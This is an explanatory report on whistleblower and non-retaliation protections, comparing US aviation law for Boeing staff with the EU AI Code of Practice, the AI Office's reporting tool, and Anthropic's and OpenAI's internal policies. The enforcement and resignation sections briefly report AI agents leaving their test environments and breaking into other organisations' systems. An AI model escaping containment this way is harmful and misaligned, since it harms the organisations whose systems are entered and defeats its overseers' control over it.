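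The statute protects people who give their employer or the federal government information about violations of aviation safety rules. It also covers people who file, testify in or assist in a proceeding about a violation, and those who are about to do any of these things. A Speak Up report about missing removal records would qualify, but a general worry that new recruits lack experience might not, unless the employee could connect it to a rule.

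Suppose an inspector reports the missing records and Boeing then places her near the bottom of a furlough ranking. She has 90 days to complain to OSHA. She must show that her report was a contributing factor, meaning that it affected the decision in some way, alone or with other factors. She can rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the timing or a manager's shifting explanations. Boeing can still avoid liability, but OSHA's text of the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* requires "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have ranked her just as low without the report. This standard favours her considerably, since most civil defendants need only show that their account is more likely than not.

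If she wins, OSHA can order Boeing to reinstate her with the same seniority, pay her lost wages and restore her benefits, according to the Teamsters union's guide *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*. Either side then has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. Appeals can go on to a review board and a federal court, according to an OSHA fact sheet. The Labor Department has 120 days after the hearing ends to issue a final order. An employer that ignores an order risks a lawsuit and an FAA fine, while an employee who complains in bad faith may owe up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the code.

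Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for whistleblowers, argues that a drafting error prevents courts from enforcing preliminary orders to reinstate whistleblowers. If this is right, an employer could keep a complainant out of her job while the case continues, even after she wins such an order. The publication also wants the president to order OSHA to keep to the statute's timetable for investigations.

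AIR21 would give less protection to a mechanic who admitted closing a door plug without its bolts, because he needs protection for the error itself. A confidential, non-punitive programme like the one that Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA have agreed in Washington state would protect him better. The FAA's expert panel found that some Boeing sites had no such programme, and recommended that Boeing and the FAA extend it to all of them.

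## Risk culture and non-retaliation in the EU Code of Practice for AI

Most of the Boeing employees interviewed by outside experts knew little about the just culture described in the company's manuals. In a voluntary code, the European Union now asks developers of the most advanced AI models to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists seven signs of such a culture, including survey answers from staff, the use of reporting channels and not retaliating against whistleblowers. Employees' enforceable right to protection from retaliation comes from the EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

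### The Code and its signatories

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risk. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of these models, such as the risk of a major accident or damage to critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet that duty. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists.

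The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the measure on risk culture. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in another way. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers worldwide, so many of the smaller signatories probably don't have to promote a risk culture.

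### What Measure 8.3 requires

Under Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company will "promote a healthy risk culture". It will also take appropriate steps to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Seven "examples of indicators" follow, shortened here:

| Indicator | What it describes |
|---|---|
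| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Conduct |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Conduct |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Conduct, mainly in how the company pays and organises staff |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Result |
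| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports | Result and conduct |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and keeps the policy easy to find | Document |
| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks | Conduct |

The last two of the seven items in Measure 8.3 are joined by "and/or", so a company need not show all seven, and the Code does not specify how many are enough. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for systemic risk, is much firmer. It lists four arrangements, such as giving oversight to a board committee, and a company with all four is presumed to have complied. Measure 8.3 has no such presumption, and it introduces its list with "examples", whereas the Code's glossary reserves "including" for lists that set a minimum.

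A company could therefore miss one of the indicators and still argue that its risk culture is healthy. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could argue in response that a company has not promoted a healthy risk culture if it publishes a whistleblower policy and then dismisses the first person to rely on it. The AI Office would have to win that argument, whereas under a plain prohibition the dismissal itself would be a breach.

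### Evidence for each kind of indicator

An official can check in minutes whether a company has published its whistleblower policy on its website, but Woodlock's survey of maintenance engineers showed that such a policy is little indication of whether people report.

The indicators that describe conduct require more investigation. If a tester's bonus depends on releasing a model by a certain date, she has a reason to find the model safe. The Code mentions this problem but gives no guidance on how much pay should depend on safety. Measure 8.1 is more specific about independence. To be presumed compliant with it, a large company must make an executive responsible for monitoring systemic risk, and that executive cannot also run research or product development.

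The survey indicator comes closest to measuring a reporting culture because it covers what staff believe. In 2015, European airline employers and unions recommended a similar comparison between rules and staff beliefs. However, the Code sets no pass mark and does not require an outside firm to run the survey or the company to publish the answers. The indicator's wording also refers to comfort in "raising concerns", so a company could do well on the survey without learning whether its engineers would admit their own mistakes.

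The indicator on reporting channels sensibly tests both whether staff use the channel and whether the company acts on reports appropriately. Boeing would have passed the first test but arguably failed the second in its handling of the reports about its part-removal instructions. A count of reports alone would not have shown whether Boeing acted on them appropriately.

Outsiders may never see this evidence. A signatory must keep track of the processes and key decisions in its risk management so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. It publishes a summary of its safety framework only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

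### The non-retaliation indicator, phrase by phrase

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer learns that the team testing a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had four days instead of the planned four weeks, and she writes to the AI Office about it.

The indicator covers retaliation "in any form", including "any direct or indirect detrimental action". Its examples are termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. It therefore covers the less visible punishments that some Boeing engineers feared, such as a worse appraisal. It also covers suing an engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

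The Code protects "any person" who acquired the reported information through work-related activities for the company, including contractors, former employees and presumably outside testers hired by the company. It does not clearly protect a colleague who helped a reporting engineer find a test schedule but sent nothing himself. It also does not protect people mentioned in a report, whereas Regulation 376/2014 does in aviation.

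The indicator is unclear about who may receive the information. It protects a person "publishing or providing information" and, some words later, adds "to competent authorities". The AI Office is presumably such an authority, although the indicator does not name it. People do not normally publish something to an authority, so the natural reading is that the engineer could also go to a newspaper, without trying the AI Office first. A company could argue that "to competent authorities" limits both verbs. However, an earlier version protected only "providing" information to authorities, which supports the broader reading, because adding "publishing" would have been pointless if it changed nothing.

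The information must concern systemic risks from the company's models. The engineer does not have to identify a broken rule, so she has more freedom to report than a Boeing employee under AIR21. But the indicator would not protect a colleague who reported that the company had misled its investors.

Finally, the engineer must have "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity", so she can be wrong. If she relied on a test log that omitted later sessions, she should still be protected, whatever her motives. Someone who passed on a rumour without checking it might not be. The test is easier to apply to facts than to forecasts. Records show whether the testers had four days, but experts may disagree about whether the model could now help someone attack a power grid. The sensible reading is that she needs good grounds for the facts she discloses, not proof that the danger is real.

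### What the indicator leaves out

If the engineer had told only her manager about the shortened tests and lost her promotion as a result, the indicator would not apply, because she had neither published the information nor taken it to an authority. Other items on the list encourage internal reporting, but none forbids punishing the person who does it. This is odd because companies generally want to hear about problems before a regulator or a journalist does. The drafters may have relied on the whistleblower directive, which does cover internal reports.

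The indicator also does not cover a reporter's own errors. Suppose another engineer sets up a test environment, accidentally leaves it connected to the internet, and notices before the model uses the connection. Like the mechanic who left an oil filter cover loose, she can fix the problem quietly or report it and give her employer evidence against herself. Measure 8.3 does not protect her from discipline for the mistake if she reports it. Even if she writes to the AI Office, the company can claim it is disciplining her for the mistake, not the disclosure.

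The Code does not distinguish honest error from gross negligence or ask companies to do so, although Annex 19 and the American rules both require airlines to define unacceptable behaviour. It covers reports of concerns and leaves reports of errors to each developer. A signatory could therefore do everything on the Code's list and still lack a just culture in the strict sense.

### Serious incidents and near misses

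If the model uses the connection to break into another company's computers, the developer must normally send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must also send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. In the Code's preamble, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

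This principle protects the company, since the company makes the report. It resembles the FAA's policy that encourages manufacturers to disclose their own violations, but it is weaker because it does not stop the AI Office from acting on the facts. The engineer gets no equivalent assurance, even though the analysis may describe her mistake in detail. A company that fears a fine may also be tempted to blame the incident on one person's carelessness.

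The same passage gives a good reason to collect information early. By the time a company learns of a serious incident, the information about what led to it may be scattered, overwritten or lost. Airlines want reports of harmless events for a similar reason. But the Code does little to bring in reports of near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. After a serious incident, a company must report any patterns from its monitoring of the released model that can reasonably be linked to the incident, such as data on near misses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, some near misses should also prompt a company to reassess its safety framework. Neither provision helps the company learn of a near miss if the engineer reconnects the cables correctly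 and tells no one.

### How a commitment became an example

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released on 19 December 2024 (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), covered whistleblowing at much greater length than the later text. It contained a separate commitment on "whistleblowing protections", which summarised the main duties in the EU directive for companies with more than 50 employees. It also suggested performance measures, including records of how many AI-related reports a company received, their type, and how quickly it responded.

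The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., March 2025) replaced this with a one-sentence commitment headed "Non-retaliation protections". Companies would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or a national authority information about systemic risks. They would also tell workers every year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed.

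According to the drafters, some of the people they consulted feared that a summary of the directive would create legal confusion wherever it differed from the original, so the drafters moved the summary to a proposed recital. Others objected that the directive did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees. In response, the drafters derived what they called "a modest non-retaliation requirement" from the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They also removed the performance measures from the whole Code. Some companies had read the performance measures for risk culture as compulsory, which the drafters said they had never intended.

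The third draft treated risk culture separately and listed five signs of it, none of which mentioned retaliation. One suggested rewards for cautious behaviour and for flagging systemic risks internally. That was the closest any of these texts came to an incentive for internal reporting, and the final version omitted it.

By July 2025 the drafters had cut the commitments for the most advanced models from 16 to ten and made non-retaliation the seventh indicator of a healthy risk culture. The final wording is broader in some ways because it covers "any person" rather than "any worker", lists forbidden acts, and includes publishing. But it is much weaker than the third draft, under which a company that dismissed someone for writing to the AI Office would have broken a commitment outright.

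Unlike the drafts, the final chapter has no notes explaining what changed. The changes were probably due in part to the general effort to shorten the Code. The drafters may also have doubted that a duty to mitigate systemic risk could support a rule about employment. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned "challenging legal constraints" and named whistleblower protection as a gap that other EU law needed to fill. The statement is consistent with a legal explanation but does not confirm it.

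The chairs recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers. They wanted it to allow anonymous communication, and they wanted people who used it to have the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a response, the option of going public, and clear rules on trade secrets.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission opened a whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language and attach documents.

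A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask reporters questions and lets them answer anonymously, whereas reporters in aviation usually have to choose between anonymity and follow-up. But if only six people knew that the cyberattack tests lasted four days, and the AI Office put that allegation to the company, an anonymous report could still reveal its author. The AI Office restricts internal access to reports, but this is less effective at protecting such identifying details than at protecting the reporter's name.

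According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the reporter within 14 whether it can handle the case. It reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. These deadlines and the anonymous inbox meet two of the chairs' requests. The right to go public or to disclose trade secrets depends on legislation, so a website cannot grant it by itself.

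The tool opened eight months before the directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. Until then, people who used it relied mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes two other AI Office channels. One takes complaints from any person or organisation, and the other is for companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company may notice that the developer's documentation is missing, but it is unlikely to know how long the developer spent on testing.

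### What the whistleblower directive adds

Article 87 of the AI Act applies Directive (EU) 2019/1937 to people who report infringements of the Act. Koivula and Koch explain how this works in an online guide for potential whistleblowers. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, and Koch founded an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

Suppose the engineer works in Paris under a French contract and believes the shortened tests breach Article 55. She can report to her company, a public authority, or both at once. A company with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel, with an impartial person or department to handle reports. It must acknowledge her report within seven days and give her feedback within three months. She is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that the information was true and showed a breach.

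If an AI company demotes an engineer after she reports a concern, the company has to prove that the demotion had nothing to do with her report. Under AIR21, a Boeing inspector must first show that her report contributed to the decision. The engineer doesn't have to show this under the European rule, so she avoids the hardest part of her case. If she wins, the remedies include reinstatement and full back pay.

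The directive is more restrictive than Measure 8.3 about going public. The engineer can do so if she has already reported and the company or authority has failed to act properly within the time allowed. She can also go public at once if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or fail because of collusion. EU countries have written this option into their laws in different ways, often as a last resort.

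The two texts also differ in scope, since Measure 8.3 covers systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken a rule, while the directive covers breaches of EU law, including attempts to get around that law's purpose. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive protects someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. This gap is significant because employees may be the only people who can see such a risk.

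The directive gives less protection to the engineer who left the test environment online. It covers her only if she had reasonable grounds to think that her mistake breached the AI Act, and many honest mistakes don't breach it. If she is covered and the company learned of the mistake only from her report, it may struggle to prove that disciplining her had nothing to do with reporting.

The directive also applies only to employment relationships that come under EU law, so it probably does not cover an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract, even if she reports a breach of the AI Act to EU authorities. Many of the people who build OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are in that position. The wording of Measure 8.3 has no such limit, but the code is voluntary, so she could not sue under it. She would have to rely on American law or on action by the AI Office.

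National laws add some uncertainty even within the EU. Every member state had adopted legislation to implement the directive by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report found weaknesses in several countries, including in protection against retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI. The Commission encountered similar delays in aviation under Regulation 376/2014.

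### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has used these powers over risk culture or retaliation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office's first requests for information addressed security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests followed incidents in the summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

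Formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. An investigation could lead to questions about risk culture. For example, officials asking how an agent reached the internet could also ask whether anyone at the company had noticed the danger beforehand and what happened to any report they made.

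Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, a whistleblower's report about careless testing might not describe a breach of the Act. An employee who reasonably believed that it did should still have the directive's protection, but in a dispute she would have to rely on that belief, and her employer's lawyers could cite the exemption against her.

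## Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's staff can report to the company that it has broken its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). They can also write to the EU's AI Office, but there they normally have to connect their concern to a breach of the AI Act. Anthropic promises to investigate these internal noncompliance reports and to protect the people who make them. Staff have several ways to report, and the board receives regular updates. But company officers run the whole process, and there is very little public evidence of how people use it.

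### Which broken promises staff can report

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from its models. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Staff can report noncompliance only with commitments the RSP makes, so its wording determines what they can report.

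Some commitments are concrete. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for this purpose. An engineer who finds a product running with a weaker filter has a fairly clear breach to report.

Other parts of the RSP are harder to breach because they commit Anthropic to less. Since February 2026 Anthropic has published safety goals in a "roadmap", but it describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments". It also recommends measures for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Earlier versions of the RSP committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. An employee who thinks the risk is too high may now have only a disagreement with management,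 where under those versions they might have had a breach to report.

Some safety concerns fall outside the RSP. If Anthropic cut its cyberattack tests from four weeks to four days, an engineer who learned of it might not be able to use this channel, because the company assesses cyber risks under a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and other laws. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page about its voluntary commitments, lists two more channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, and a general forum for suggesting improvements. The engineer would therefore have to work out which document covers the broken promise before she knew where to report it. Boeing employees had similar difficulty with their company's overlapping channels.

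### How a report reaches the board

Suppose the engineer discovers that a product ran for two weeks with a weakened filter, and suspects that her manager allowed it in order to meet a launch date. The procedure for reporting this is in Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. The company released the current version internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March.

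An employee can first ask informally whether something would be a breach. This helps because many of the RSP's commitments leave room for judgement and she may not want to accuse anyone by mistake. But an informal question does not count as a report, so it does not trigger the company's duties to investigate, keep a record and inform the board. If a colleague wrongly reassures her, the matter could end there. Concerns that Boeing staff raised in conversation could get lost in much the same way.

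An Anthropic employee can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The hotline runs on NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. An Anthropic employee who publicly described an earlier version of the system said the tool gave each reporter a random password for logging in again, adding documents and exchanging messages with the company. The web address was open to anyone, so people could file from a personal device or after leaving the company. Like the AI Office's inbox, the system let an investigator ask questions without learning the reporter's name.

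Anthropic's compliance team triages the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer or another chosen leader then investigates. The officer, who in December 2025 was co-founder Jared Kaplan, is responsible for putting the RSP into practice. The RSP requires Anthropic to give staff a choice of recipients for their reports, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

If the investigator confirms that the filter was too weak, Anthropic must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It must document the report and the findings whatever the outcome. The board receives quarterly updates on both confirmed and unsubstantiated reports. If Anthropic confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must also tell the board promptly, and it can choose whether to tell the public.

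A filter weak enough to let someone plan a biological attack would presumably require prompt notice to the board, while a test completed a few days late would probably appear only in the next quarterly update. Including the unsubstantiated reports is sensible, because the board then learns that a report was made even if an investigator wrongly dismisses it. But a director who sees only the figures would need to ask for the details to spot the mistake.

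The policy also has a section on "protected activity", a legal term for conduct that an employer may not punish. According to AIWI, Anthropic considers employees legally protected from retaliation if they raise concerns internally about RSP noncompliance. AIWI wanted to clarify which law Anthropic was relying on. The legal basis matters because the RSP is voluntary, so breaking it is not necessarily illegal, and a court might not protect an employee merely because her employer's policy describes her as protected.

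### What changed after December 2025

Anthropic had a noncompliance process well before it published the policy in December 2025. AIWI had been campaigning since July for AI companies to publish such policies, and credited Anthropic as the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This credit may be slightly generous, since Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 in the same month.

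Under the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's conduct went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic says the February update added reporting channels, created the route for informal inquiries and matched the policy to the rewritten RSP. The current RSP also requires that at least one board member receive any report about the officer.

The change only partly answers an older criticism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the director who handled reports about the officer when the Anthropic employee described the earlier system. Others in the discussion pointed out that someone with a concern about the chief executive might not want to take it to his sister. The employee agreed to suggest adding another board member.

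The RSP still doesn't require the director who receives a report to be independent of management. The special rule applies only to reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, not to reports about the chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors, could fill this gap. The RSP entitles the trust to regular briefings on risk but gives it no stated role in noncompliance reports.

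### Company officers as investigators

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the RSP where it is unclear, and proposes changes to it together with the chief executive. The officer also investigates claims that the company has broken the RSP. If the officer approved the launch with the weakened filter, the engineer would in effect be asking the officer to review that approval. She can choose another recipient, but that person would still be a senior colleague of the officer.

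The RSP prohibits outside experts who review Anthropic's Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the dangers of its models, from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. It sets no such condition for people who investigate noncompliance. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). An executive who holds shares might lose money by confirming a serious breach just before a sale.

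There is still a reasonable case for an internal investigator, because the officer understands the technical details and has the authority to get the filter repaired that day. An outside body like NASA could protect the engineer's identity, but it would have to persuade Anthropic to act. The FAA's failure to use United's warning in 1974 showed that a report achieves little when its recipient does not know what to do with it.

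Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its RSP compliance about once a year. The reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. For example, a reviewer might confirm that the officer investigated the engineer's report promptly and documented it, without asking whether the officer reached the right conclusion.

The protection against retaliation is weaker than the reporting procedure. An employee who believes she was punished for a report takes her complaint to a manager or to her human resources partner. She can avoid her own manager if he was responsible, but whoever hears the complaint still works for the company it concerns. An outside recipient would be more valuable for these complaints than for the original reports, because judging whether a poor appraisal was retaliation requires independence more than technical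 knowledge.

### The limits of anonymity

Only the hotline tool offers anonymity. An engineer who asks an informal question and then sends an anonymous report on the same subject may already have identified herself. She would also have to give her name to complain of retaliation.

The tool can't hide her identity if only three people knew about the weakened filter. The employee who described the earlier system acknowledged that the company could do little about this beyond promising not to retaliate. Anthropic's growth may make the problem worse, since the company now restricts some information more tightly. It used to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, but since July 2026 it has promised only to share them with at least 200 employees. Other cleared staff receive a version with a few passages removed. The restriction has a plausible security reason,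 but it means that fewer people can notice an error in the most sensitive passages and that it is easier to guess who reported it.

In its plans for models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also intends to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by staff. These logs could help an investigator confirm what happened to the filter, but they could also show who had looked up its settings shortly before an anonymous report arrived. The governance section of the RSP does not restrict the use of logs to identify reporters. A rule against this would place little burden on the company and make the promise of anonymity more credible.

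### When the engineer made the mistake herself

Suppose instead that the engineer weakened the filter by accident while testing a change, noticed two days later and restored it. She may be the only person who knows. Her report would be both a noncompliance report and an error report, because she would be telling the company that it had broken the RSP and that she had caused the breach.

Anthropic promises not to retaliate against an employee for reporting that she changed a filter by mistake, but the policy offers no leniency for the mistake itself. The word "proportional" in the RSP would allow a sensible manager to treat it as an honest slip and redesign the test procedure, or a harsher one to give her a formal warning. She can't know in advance which will happen, whereas American airlines must at least set out their disciplinary rules beforehand. The anonymous hotline helps her somewhat,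 but an investigator who asks who changed the filter will soon identify her.

Anthropic has shown that it can discuss some errors without assigning blame. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed several shortfalls. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal in every case. It attributed the shortfalls partly to unclear or impractical rules, extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and promised to track compliance better.

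In its review, Anthropic in effect asked Reason's question of whether the procedure was workable. If a three-month deadline made staff rush their tests, changing it was reasonable. A sceptic could reply that a company that writes its own rules can always end a breach by relaxing the rule. The review also concerned failures by the organisation, so it doesn't establish how a manager would treat an individual engineer whose mistake had exposed the company to real danger.

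### Raising concerns in open chat

The best argument for Anthropic's arrangements may be that staff rarely need the formal channel. The employee who described the earlier system said that in practice they would post a concern in whichever internal chat channel seemed most suitable, usually one the whole company could read. Staff occasionally did this to check whether something complied with the RSP, and the employee was confident that colleagues would welcome more serious concerns too.

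If this is typical, open discussion has advantages over a hotline. Someone who knows the answer can reply within minutes, several people can correct a misunderstanding, and a manager can't quietly suppress a message that hundreds of colleagues have read. The formal channel would then handle the few cases too sensitive to discuss openly, so a low number of formal reports would be no cause for concern.

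But this is one person's account, from a time when Anthropic was much smaller, and confident employees may be unusually willing to explain their company's culture to outsiders. Asking in public whether a test met the RSP's requirements is also easier than writing that one's manager knowingly ignored them. The employee had trouble finding the hotline because they could not remember the name of the internal link, and had to search for it in a list. Someone else might fail to find a channel they seldom need, so the employee added alternative names for the link.

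### What is known about the channel's use

Only Anthropic can determine how many people have used the channel and what happened to them. AIWI notes that Anthropic once shared some of this information informally, during a review of its RSP work with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In December 2025 AIWI was still urging the company to publish such information regularly. The RSP requires quarterly updates to the board, but not to the public.

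AIWI's preliminary assessment was favourable. It welcomed the publication of the policy because outsiders could now criticise it, and called Anthropic the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its own whistleblowing system. Anthropic had promised internal and external reviews but had not explained what they would measure. AIWI also wanted to know how far the policy covered research partners and contractors. It did not judge the quality of the protections or the culture behind them, and planned a detailed evaluation later.

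AIWI next wants companies to publish the number of reports, how many reporters choose anonymity, how often they suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. Together, these figures would be much more informative than the number of reports alone. If Anthropic received two reports in a year, for example, that could mean that staff settle nearly everything in open chat, or that they are afraid to report. Fear would be the more likely explanation if both reports were anonymous and an independent survey found that most staff distrusted the channel.

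AIWI supports its case for caution with figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. About 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021 involved someone who had first reported inside the company, as did 95 per cent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The high second figure is to be expected, because most people report internally first and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The figures do not show how likely an internal reporter is to suffer retaliation, at Anthropic or elsewhere, but they suggest that a company should test its internal protections at least as carefully as its procedure for receiving reports.

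### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

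Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would do so later because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Neither the interview nor the press coverage of his posts and later testimony mentions any attempt to use Anthropic's internal channels, or any retaliation, so his case can't show whether the noncompliance channel works.

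A noncompliance report would have suited Coxon's complaint poorly in any case. Anthropic argues in the RSP that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Coxon objected to this reasoning and to the race it was meant to justify. Because the policy was part of what he opposed, a thorough investigation could have found that Anthropic was following it. He could have raised the matter in the company's general forum for safety concerns, but only Anthropic's leaders could have changed its course.

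He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and he cited this as evidence that he had nothing to gain from the company's success. Employees had to stay for six months to receive their first shares. This rule also affects new employees who are considering an internal report, because if they lost their jobs over it, they would lose the shares too.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and first replied publicly in general terms, telling CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. In a CNN interview on 13 September, Dario Amodei said that he and Coxon agreed on more than they disagreed on. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had called for the industry to pace its progress without halting model training. Coxon had suggested that a temporary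 ban on improving models might be necessary. Neither reply, as paddo reports them, addressed how staff raise concerns inside the company.

The response from Coxon's former colleagues is better evidence about the culture. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan points out that current employees had rarely confirmed such claims after earlier resignations.

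Both men evidently felt able to discuss the danger under their own names, which fits the claim that Anthropic's staff speak openly. But they were expressing a general view that their chief executive largely shared. An engineer who reports that a named manager weakened a filter to meet a launch date takes a different risk, because she is accusing someone who can affect her career.

Coxon repeated his warnings before the New York City Council on 5 October. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had asked him to appear and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon told the council that AI companies run on a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC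 council*, 2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta replied at the hearing that they were intently focused on safety.

This accusation was broader than the one Coxon had made in September. He may have been describing the whole industry, or he may have been thinking of the incidents that summer in which models from both his former employers broke out of their test environments. If he knew of specific cases in which Anthropic had cut corners, an investigator would need the dates, the decisions and the names of the people involved, which are also the details most likely to get an employee into trouble.

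## OpenAI's policy on raising concerns and the dismissals of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate a break-in at another company by OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they repeatedly mishandled sensitive information. The company's written policy against retaliation mainly protects staff who raise concerns internally or with public authorities, but much of the dispute is about conversations with outside researchers.

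### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, as the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because they could not be sure that OpenAI would never carry it out.

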